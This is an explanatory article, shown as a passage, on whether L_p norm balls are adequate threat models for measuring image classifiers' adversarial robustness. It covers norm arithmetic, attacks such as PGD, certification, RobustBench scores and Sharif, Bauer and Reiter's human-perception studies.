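# Do L_p norms predict how robust a classifier is?

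## What L_p norms measure and how robustness is scored with them

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's capacity to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs on purpose. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". To claim that a classifier withstands small alterations, researchers need a measure of "small". They have mostly used L_p norms, a family of formulas that turn the difference between two images into a single number. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in 2018 that closeness in an L_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. If they are right, a good score in such a norm may be weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

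### Perturbations and threat models

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. That makes 3,072 numbers per image, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. If x is such a list, f(x) is the label that the classifier f returns for it. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length. Adding it to x, number by number, gives the altered image x + δ.

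Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) point out in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that calling a perturbation small requires choosing a distance function and a scale that separates small from large. These choices define the threat model, the stated set of changes that an attacker may make. When the distance function is a norm, the scale is a radius ε, and all the images within that radius of the original image x form a norm ball. A typical threat model for CIFAR-10 allows any perturbation δ whose L-infinity norm is at most 8/255. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) also let the attacker know everything about the classifier, which is called the white-box setting.

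An adversarial example is an altered image within the threat model that the classifier gets wrong even though its true label, the class that people would assign to the altered image, has stayed the same. In the usual formula, as given by Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, x + δ is adversarial if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the label of the original image. The formula includes no check that y is still the true label of x + δ, so this depends on the choice of the radius ε. Croce and colleagues explain that researchers choose the set of permitted changes so that every image in it should still deserve the label y, which means that each radius rests on an assumption about how people would label those images.

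### What each norm counts

For a perturbation with n values, the L_p norm is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

Take δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), a change to an "image" of four values.

- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity, the limit of the formula as p grows, is the largest single change: 0.4.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all: 2.

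L0 is grouped with the L_p norms but isn't strictly a norm. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because the exponent 1/p would divide by zero, and the count also fails one of the conditions that define a norm. Doubling a perturbation must double its norm, but 2δ = (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0) still has an L0 of 2. What L0 counts also varies. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts pixels and treats a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs, so the maximum L0 on a CIFAR-10 image is 1,024 rather than 3,072.

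Under an L-infinity limit, an attacker can change every input value, but each by no more than the same small amount. An L2 limit applies to the overall Euclidean size of the change, so the attacker can change many values slightly or a few values more. Under an L0 limit, the attacker can change only a few values, but by any amount.

Two inequalities tie L2 and L-infinity together:

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √n · ‖δ‖_∞.

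The left side becomes an equality when only one value changes, the right side when all values change by the same amount. For an image of four values the gap between the two extremes is a factor of 2. For CIFAR-10 it is √3,072, about 55, and that makes the conversion between norms very loose. The radii in common use on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Three perturbations show how they relate:

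| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | Values changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every value | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| L2 budget of 0.5 spent on one value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

Neither the L-infinity ball nor the L2 ball contains the other. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on one value moves it by half its range, about 16 times what the L-infinity radius permits. An attacker who had to respect both limits could shift at most 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255.

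The same arithmetic shows what a result in one norm guarantees in the other. If a classifier is right on every image within an L2 distance of 0.5 of x, it is also right for every L-infinity change up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. A classifier that is right throughout the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 is certain to be right only for L2 changes up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 radius. Any protection beyond those figures depends on the classifier and has to be measured.

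### How L2 and L-infinity entered the field

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that would change a network's answer while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They reported the average distortion as a root mean square, which is the L2 length divided by √n, where n is the number of pixel values. An L2 length of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image is 0.009 on that scale.

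A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a separate argument for L-infinity in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range. If every element of δ is smaller than that, a classifier should give the same answer. Bounding the largest element is the natural way to require that every element be small.

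They then showed why such changes can do so much harm. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's n values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the total rises by ε times n times the average weight size. This shift grows with n, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε. With 3,072 values and ε = 1/255, the total rises by about twelve times the average weight size. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to neural networks. It computes how the training loss varies with each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, classified a photograph.

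The storage-precision argument covers only very small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for a different reason: each pixel is roughly ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits. The 8/255 now usual on CIFAR-10 is eight times the storage step, so it needs a similar justification based on legibility. Risse and colleagues looked for stated reasons behind the customary radii and knew of none.

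Fewer researchers favor L0. Carlini and Wagner attribute the argument for it to Papernot and colleagues, and they built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work had used all three.

### The scores

Most papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run attacks, algorithms that search the ball for a δ that causes an error, and count the images on which the search fails. A weak attack may miss errors that exist, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. The gap can be large. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

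Another score, the minimum-norm distance, uses no fixed radius. For a given image, it is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err. Researchers differ slightly over what counts as an error. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) look for the smallest L2 change that flips the classifier's own answer, whether or not that answer was right, and average it over the data. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a mistake. A classifier that returns "cat" for every image is perfectly robust by the definition of Fawzi and colleagues, because its answer never flips, but with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is 10% at every radius.

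They also give an example of the opposite failing. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and all the vertical ones are brighter by a tiny constant. A classifier that just adds up an image's brightness gets every label right, but a barely visible dimming reverses its answer. A classifier can therefore have either accuracy or robustness without the other.

Zhao gives an exact formula for the minimum-norm distance of a classifier that decides by the sign of a weighted sum w·x + b. The distance is |w·x + b| divided by ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The divisor is the L2 length of the weights for the L2 distance, and the sum of their absolute values for the L-infinity distance. Suppose two such classifiers have weights (5, 0) and (3, 4), and the sum at some x is 1 for both. Both lists of weights have L2 length 5, so both classifiers have an L2 distance of 0.2. Their L-infinity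 distances are 1/5 = 0.2 and 1/7 ≈ 0.14. For inputs with 3,072 values, two classifiers with the same L2 distance can have L-infinity distances that differ by a factor of 55.

A robustness curve connects the two kinds of score, robust accuracy at a fixed radius and average minimum distance. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced it as a first step towards separating the analysis of a model from the choice of radius and norm. In the definition that Risse and colleagues use, the height of the curve at ε is the probability that some image within distance ε of x gets a label other than y. Other authors plot the complement, robust accuracy, against the radius. Each robust accuracy score is one point on that plot, and the average minimum distance is the area under it. Suppose that five test images have minimum L-infinity distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, where 0 marks an image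 that the classifier gets wrong even when it is unperturbed. Ordinary accuracy is then 80%, robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, and the average minimum distance is 0.036.

How much a result at one radius leaves out depends on how robust error changes with the radius. Risse and colleagues give a toy example in which one classifier has a robust error of 50% at both ε and 2ε, and another has none at ε and 100% at 2ε, so which one looks more robust depends on the radius chosen. Of the 22 papers they checked from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one radius. Other ways to summarise the distances, listed by Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, include adversarial frequency, the share of images whose minimum distance falls within a given radius, and adversarial severity, the average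 distance among those images.

Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size can change the classifier's answer on a given image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) plots, for each radius r, the share of test images that the method both labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. Randomised smoothing bases its answer on many copies of the image with random noise added, and its guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack. Certificates are often conservative, so this gap can be wide.

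Researchers measure corruption accuracy by degrading test images with noise, blur, fog and similar changes at several levels of severity, then averaging the classifier's accuracy over all of them. The test involves no attacker and usually no norm, and the changes are often easy to see. Robust accuracy depends instead on the worst change in a ball, so the two scores can differ even when the perturbations have the same length. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise of much greater L2 length than adversarial noise, by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of input dimensions, because random noise usually has only a small component in the direction that most affects the classifier's output.

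### Three questions in one

"Do L_p norms predict robustness?" can mean several things, and evidence on one of them may have no bearing on the rest.

*Does a small norm mean that people see the same thing?* This question is about human observers and could be studied without a classifier. "The same thing" can mean strictly that people notice no difference, or more loosely that they still recognise the same object. Robust accuracy needs only the looser sense, because a visible change that preserves the true label is still a fair test. Few authors claim that norms match human vision closely. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work that found norms to be reasonable approximations, but added that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. Zhao calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

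The size of a perturbation predicts accuracy partly by definition. Robust accuracy can never rise as the radius grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. This doesn't settle whether two different changes of equal size do similar harm, or whether a classifier's accuracy at one radius indicates its accuracy at another. For linear classifiers, the result on random noise already shows that the answer to the first question is not a simple yes.

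To test whether a score in one norm predicts accuracy under other changes, researchers compare results across threat models, from L-infinity to L2, or from either to rotation, fog or a shift in colour. The inequalities between norms guarantee a little robustness from one norm to another, as the CIFAR-10 figures show. They guarantee almost nothing for rotation, because turning a picture by a few degrees can change many pixel values by large amounts. Croce and colleagues, who rank classifiers using L_p balls, describe robustness to small L_p perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. Even if a norm agreed with human eyesight in every case, a classifier with a high score in that norm might still fail in fog.

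## The case for L_p norms as the standard measure

There is a case for using L_p norms even if they don't match human perception. Carlini and Wagner granted that no metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly, but they didn't judge which norm was best and left building a better metric to future work. They still had a practical reason to use L_p norms. Supporters of defensive distillation had based their case on two of these norms, so testing the defence meant attacking it under the same norms.

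### An exact test and an easy one

Anyone can check a rule defined by a norm and a radius. Suppose one team reports 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. A second team can refute the figure by publishing altered images that the classifier gets wrong. Readers subtract the originals, find the largest difference and compare it with 8/255. They don't need human judges or a second neural network. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement for the norms, but they still call norm-based threat models a natural starting point because the norm is easy to compute and doesn't depend on the task.

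A fixed rule also makes results from different years comparable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a fairly small network, ResNet-18. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists 44.04% for a much larger network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper that made adversarial training a standard defence. Both figures use the same radius and suite of attacks, so a reader can conclude that a small network trained in 2026 by a method that needs little compute beats a large one from 2018.

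One argument for L_p norms is that they can test a classifier on very small changes, which should be easy to handle. In their most extreme example, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large image classifier, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Each stored value moved by at most one step out of 255, which nobody can see. Under any theory of perception, however different from an L_p norm, the altered photograph would keep its original label.

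Real attackers can make changes outside an L_p ball, but if they can also make every change inside it, accuracy against them cannot exceed robust accuracy on the ball. A low score therefore rules out robustness against these stronger attackers, though a high score doesn't establish it. Ordinarily trained networks do very badly on this test. RobustBench, for example, lists a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% at a radius of 8/255. The argument assumes that every image in the ball keeps its label. This is certain when pixel values change by one storage step, but at larger radii it needs support from studies of how people label attacked images.

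### The largest rise in loss

The norms are also mathematically convenient. An attacker wants to raise the classifier's loss, the number that training tries to make small. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, a list with one slope for each input value. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by approximately

g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The largest value this sum can take when ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε is ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L_q norm is the dual of the L_p norm.

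Hölder's inequality supplies the upper limit. It states that g·δ is never more than ‖g‖_q times ‖δ‖_p, and the second factor is at most ε. To see that the attacker can reach this limit, take

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

Because (q − 1)p = q, the values |δᵢ|^p add up to ε^p, so this perturbation has norm ε. Substituting it into g·δ gives ε · Σ|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), which simplifies to ε‖g‖_q. The formula for δ covers L2 and L-infinity, but for L1 the attacker puts the whole budget on the value with the steepest slope.

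Take a gradient of (2, −1, 0, 2) and a radius of 0.1:

| Limit on δ | Dual norm of g | Best perturbation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1: 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 5 | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| L2 | L2: √9 = 3 | (0.067, −0.033, 0, 0.067) | 0.3 |
| L1 | L-infinity: 2 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 |

The first row is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Zhao's distance formula for linear classifiers follows from the same result, because the attacker has to shift the weighted sum by |w·x + b| and each unit of radius shifts it by ‖w‖_q.

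One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. The L_p ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, yet finding the best first-order perturbation takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

### Projected gradient descent

The estimate g·δ is exact only for a linear function. A neural network's loss curves, so the slopes at x may be misleading a short distance away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore replaced the single step of the fast gradient sign method with several smaller ones, a refinement that, as Carlini and Wagner report, produced better attacks. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general form of this idea:

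1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Take a short step of size α in the best direction for the norm. For L-infinity, move every value by α according to the sign of its slope. For L2, move along the gradient itself, scaled to length α.
4. If the total perturbation now lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest perturbation inside. Then clip any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
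5. Repeat from the second step until the classifier errs or the steps run out.

The attack increases the loss. Its name includes the word "descent" because maximising the loss is equivalent to minimising its negative.

Suppose an image has two values, the L-infinity radius is 8 and the step size is 3, all in units of 1/255. If the slopes have signs (+, −) at the start and after the first step, the perturbation moves from (0, 0) to (3, −3) and then to (6, −6). If the second slope then turns positive, the next step leads to (9, −3), which projection cuts back to (8, −3). A single step of size 8 would have gone to (8, −8), because it uses only the slopes at the starting point.

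Projection is just as simple in L2. The point (9, −3) has a length of 9.5, so to bring it inside an L2 ball of radius 8, the attacker shrinks both values by the same factor, which gives (7.6, −2.5). Many other distance measures have no such shortcut, and an attacker may need a separate search to get back inside the permitted set.

The same procedure is the basis of adversarial training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the goal as

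min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the sum runs over the training images. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The inner search is expensive: Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it makes training 3 to 30 times slower. To save time, they use one PGD step per image for most of training and three in a short final stage, but 20 when they test the result.

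### Certificates

A failed attack shows only that one attack didn't work, while a certificate rules out every attack within a norm ball. Such certificates are possible largely because norm balls have simple geometry. Cohen and colleagues derived one for L2 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the label that an existing classifier gives most often to the noisy copies.

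Suppose the existing classifier gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, more than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5. Dividing by 55, the factor from the inequality between the norms, shows that the same certificate covers L-infinity changes of only about 3/255.

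The formula follows from how Gaussian noise spreads. Moving an image by δ moves its cloud of noisy copies by δ. The noise is the same in every direction, so the overlap between the old and new clouds depends only on the L2 length of δ relative to σ. The top label's probability falls most when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which in that worst case lowers the probability from 0.9 to one half.

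A larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p_A. At p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, the radius with σ = 0.5 is only 0.13. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

Other certificates give guarantees without sampling. RobustBench includes a small network with 32.24% provable robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, only 0.4 points below its 32.64% accuracy under attack. But the guarantee comes with low accuracy on unaltered test images, of which the network labels only 44.73% correctly.

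### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For networks without certificates, the score can overstate robustness if the attack is weak. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to give researchers less discretion in choosing the attack. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One of them raises the usual training loss, and the other raises a loss based on the gaps between the scores of different classes. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

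AutoAttack needs no tuning, so researchers can't make their own defence look stronger by choosing poor attack settings. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains that Square Attack adds a safeguard against defences that merely hide their gradients, because it doesn't use gradients.

AutoAttack can measure much lower robust accuracy than plain PGD. In a test by Croce and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 images, one network had 58% robust accuracy under a basic PGD attack and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four components. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a method that scores 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. It also reports that networks trained against the one-step fast gradient sign attack at 8/255 labelled 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but none under AutoAttack.

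RobustBench tests published classifiers with AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues generally accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when making a prediction. In their view, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed to exploit the weaknesses of a particular defence, and rank each classifier by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

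These submissions can change the ranking. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first for L-infinity on CIFAR-10. It ranks second because its score fell to 73.10% under an attack that replaced the troublesome part of the network with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. Another network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when it was tested on perturbations computed on the model it was built from.

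### Scores from 2020 to 2026

In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 scores on RobustBench were 65.87% for L-infinity and 80.53% for L2. The table compares these with the leading scores in 2026. It also covers ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The 2020 figure for ImageNet is the score of the best listed model from that year.

| Test | Best in 2020 | Best on RobustBench in 2026 | Gain in points |
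|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 65.87% | 73.71% | 7.84 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, radius 0.5 | 80.53% | 84.97% | 4.44 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, radius 4/255 | 38.14% | 59.68% | 21.54 |

RobustBench has no L2 table for ImageNet, and its L-infinity table omits a result that Wang and colleagues reported in January 2024. Their network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than 11 points above the listed leader, with a billion parameters and more than a billion training images. Although they trained it only against L-infinity perturbations, it also beat the best earlier L-infinity-trained model by 14.2 points at an L2 radius of 2.

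More data and computing power account for much of the progress. The leading L-infinity model on CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained on 500 million samples, about seven in eight of them synthetic.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The ten most robust L-infinity models on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet the gap is 13.06 points. Part of the gap comes from the robust models' weaker network designs. Over all the ImageNet models, the average gap is 17.88 points against the best ordinary classifier but 8.52 against one of matching design.

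### Stalled scores and the aim of 100%

Muthukumar and colleagues observe that progress on RobustBench has levelled off, and the CIFAR-10 tables support this. The leading L-infinity score in late 2020 was about 22 points higher than the 2018 model's, but it rose by only 8 more points by 2024. When Bunzel examined the tables in July 2026, neither contained a model published after 2024.

However, a leaderboard without new entries is weak evidence that better models are impossible. The missing ImageNet result shows that good models don't always reach the leaderboard. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* also attributes part of the earlier difficulty to inefficient training. In that study, a network with less than a third of the previous leader's parameters, trained on the same budget, scored about a point higher in robust accuracy.

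Muthukumar and colleagues make the deeper objection that perfect robust accuracy "might be neither achievable nor desirable". They alter a photograph of a rose hip in two ways with the same L-infinity norm. One alteration adds noise but leaves the fruit recognisable, while the other turns the picture into an image of a different class. Any L-infinity ball around the original photograph that contains the noisy version also contains the other one. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy on that ball would have to label both as rose hips, and it would be wrong about the second. A smaller ball avoids this mistake but leaves out noise that the classifier ought to handle.

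The objection is logically sound, and it shows that a larger radius is not always a better test. It is less clear how much this matters at the usual radii. The changes in the example behind the objection have an L-infinity norm of 240/255, which is 60 times the ImageNet radius of 4/255. If almost every image keeps its label under changes of up to 4/255, the highest possible score at that radius is close to 100%, and a leading score of 60% or 70% still reflects real errors.

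Defenders of the norms can also keep the test without aiming for a perfect score. Finding enough adversarial examples refutes a claimed score, whether or not 100% is attainable. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack has done this on a large scale, lowering almost all the published robustness figures re-examined with it. RobustBench lists four proposed defences, two of them from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, that have between 0% and 1.35% robust accuracy at 8/255 but label about 90% of unaltered images correctly. Disputes about which images in the ball deserve a different label could not plausibly account for scores that low.

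AutoAttack can only refute robustness claims that specify a norm and a radius. It can't disprove a claim that a classifier is "robust" without a stated threat model. Muthukumar and colleagues accept this need for precision in their proposed replacement for L_p norms. They designed it so that an attacker can still project efficiently onto the permitted set, then adapted AutoAttack to it and tested classifiers from RobustBench.

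## The case of Sharif, Bauer and Reiter against L_p norms

Robust accuracy is meaningful only if the images inside the norm ball keep their labels. In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) checked this by asking people to label images a known distance from an original. They combined the answers with earlier work on rotated and shifted images.

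### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Let x be a benign image, one that nobody has tampered with, and let x̂ be an altered version of it. D(x, x̂) is the distance between them, for example the L2 length of x̂ − x. Researchers who use L_p norms treat the two images as similar when D(x, x̂) ≤ ε. Sharif and colleagues ask whether this condition is necessary for similarity and whether it is sufficient:

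- The condition is necessary if every pair of images that look alike satisfies D(x, x̂) ≤ ε.
- The condition is sufficient if every pair of images that satisfies D(x, x̂) ≤ ε looks alike.

One pair of images that look alike but lie more than ε apart is enough to refute necessity, and one pair within ε of each other that look different is enough to refute sufficiency.

If two images can look the same to people without being close in L_p distance, an attacker who searches only the L_p ball around an image misses the adversarial examples outside it. A defender who tests only inside the ball overestimates the classifier's robustness, because it can still misclassify those examples. Adversarial training inside the ball doesn't help against them either, because the training data never includes them.

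If a small L_p distance doesn't guarantee that two images look alike, an attack may return an image that people would label differently from the original. The attack counts as a success even though the classifier may have been right to change its answer. A defender then tries to preserve a label that is now wrong. Adversarial training makes this worse because it attaches the original label to every perturbed image. If a perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into what people read as an 8, the network learns to label that 8 as a 3.

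These failures distort scores in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 100 images wrong under attack, and 10 of those 30 altered images look like another class. The reported robust accuracy is 70%, but the true figure could be as high as 80%. Suppose also that slight rotations fool the classifier on 50 of the 70 images it got right. Its accuracy against all altered images that still look like the originals, rotations included, is then at most 30%.

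### Rotated and shifted images

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter drew on earlier papers for evidence that images can look alike without being close in an L_p norm. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues described the convention of the time, which counted an altered image as a valid adversarial example if and only if it lay within ε of the original. They agreed that images close enough in a norm look alike, but not that images that look alike must be close. A small rotation or translation (a sideways or vertical shift) usually leaves a picture looking similar but can move it a long way in an L_p norm.

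For example, a row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 forms thin black and white stripes. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, so that the next stripe enters at the edge, the values become 1, 0, 1, 0. The stripes look the same, but every value has changed by the full range. The distance between the two rows is 4 in L0, 2 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity, the largest possible in each norm for four pixels. Photographs are smoother, but a slight shift has the same effect wherever a dark area meets a light one.

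Sharif and colleagues report how far slightly rotated and translated CIFAR-10 images are from the originals. The altered images differ in at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values. Their L2 distance is at least 15.83, about 32 times the usual radius of 0.5, and their L-infinity distance is at least 0.87, about 28 times 8/255.

Making the ball large enough to include these images would ruin the test. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey by setting every pixel value to 0.5, and a radius of 0.87 allows much larger changes. An L0 limit of 3,010 would let the attacker replace 98% of the image.

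Rotations and shifts also fool classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on each image, looking for one that caused an error.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
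| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training | 80.21% | 6.02% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.65% | 1.20% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 75.96% | 31.42% |

On MNIST, the network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations did far worse than the ordinarily trained one. Rotating an image can push parts of it out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy still fell from 91.81% to 6.55%.

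The attack also shows that researchers who leave the norm ball can no longer rely on gradient-based search, which works so well inside it. A gradient-based search with 200 steps left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.69% accuracy, while trying all the combinations brought it down to 2.80%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the gradient search gets stuck on them.

The strength of the counterexample depends on what "similar" means. Anyone who sees the original beside a copy tilted by 30 degrees will notice the difference, so an image at that limit is similar only in the sense that it shows the same object. A shift of one or two pixels is much harder to spot, especially for someone who hasn't seen the original. Sharif and colleagues didn't ask their participants about rotated images, but this half of their argument hardly needs a survey, since few people would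 deny that a ship moved two pixels to the left is still a ship.

### Three studies of what people see

Sufficiency was harder to refute, because Engstrom and colleagues, like most of the field, assumed it. Sharif and colleagues ran an online study for each of L0, L2 and L-infinity. The abstract of the workshop paper gives the number of participants as 299, but the revised text of July 2018 gives it as 399, with 201 for L0 and 99 for each of the other norms.

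Every study had three conditions. In the benign condition, people labelled unaltered images. In the imperceptible-attack condition, they labelled images that the researchers had altered to fool a neural network without misleading a person. In the perceptible-attack condition, the alterations were about as large in the norm, but the researchers had designed them to mislead people too. Each participant saw images from only one condition, so nobody could recognise an altered picture from having seen the clean version earlier. Participants also rated how confident they were in their answers.

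The researchers attacked one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, both among the most resistant available at the time. They expected that images that fooled these networks would also fool weaker ones.

**L0 on handwritten digits.** The benign condition used 75 MNIST digits. For the imperceptible attacks, Sharif and colleagues used a method from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). The method computes how strongly each pixel affects each of the network's outputs, then alters the pixels that contribute most to the wrong answer. They let it change at most 15% of the pixels. It succeeded on 68 of the 75 digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average, or about 38 of 784. Papernot and colleagues had reported a similar average of 4.02%.

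A member of the team made the perceptible attacks by hand, opening the 75 digits in GIMP, a photo editor, and redrawing parts of them while watching how the network responded. The aim was to make both people and the network read a different digit while changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, slightly fewer than the automatic attack did.

For the L2 study, Sharif and colleagues randomly picked 100 small photographs from CIFAR-10 that the network classified correctly. Every altered image lay at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from its original. To control how different the images looked at that distance, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

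Each imperceptible attack started from an image at distance 6 that had a high SSIM with the original. The attack then followed the network's gradient towards an error, and after every step the researchers rescaled the perturbation to length 6. The perceptible attacks worked the same way but started from an image with a low SSIM.

Two changes to an image can have the same L2 length but produce very different pictures. Brightening every value by 0.108 moves the image a distance of 6 but preserves every outline, as long as no value exceeds its maximum. An attacker could instead blur the outlines with a change of the same length. The general reason, which Borji (2022) gives in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, is that an L_p norm treats all pixels the same, although people depend on some, such as those along edges, more than on others.

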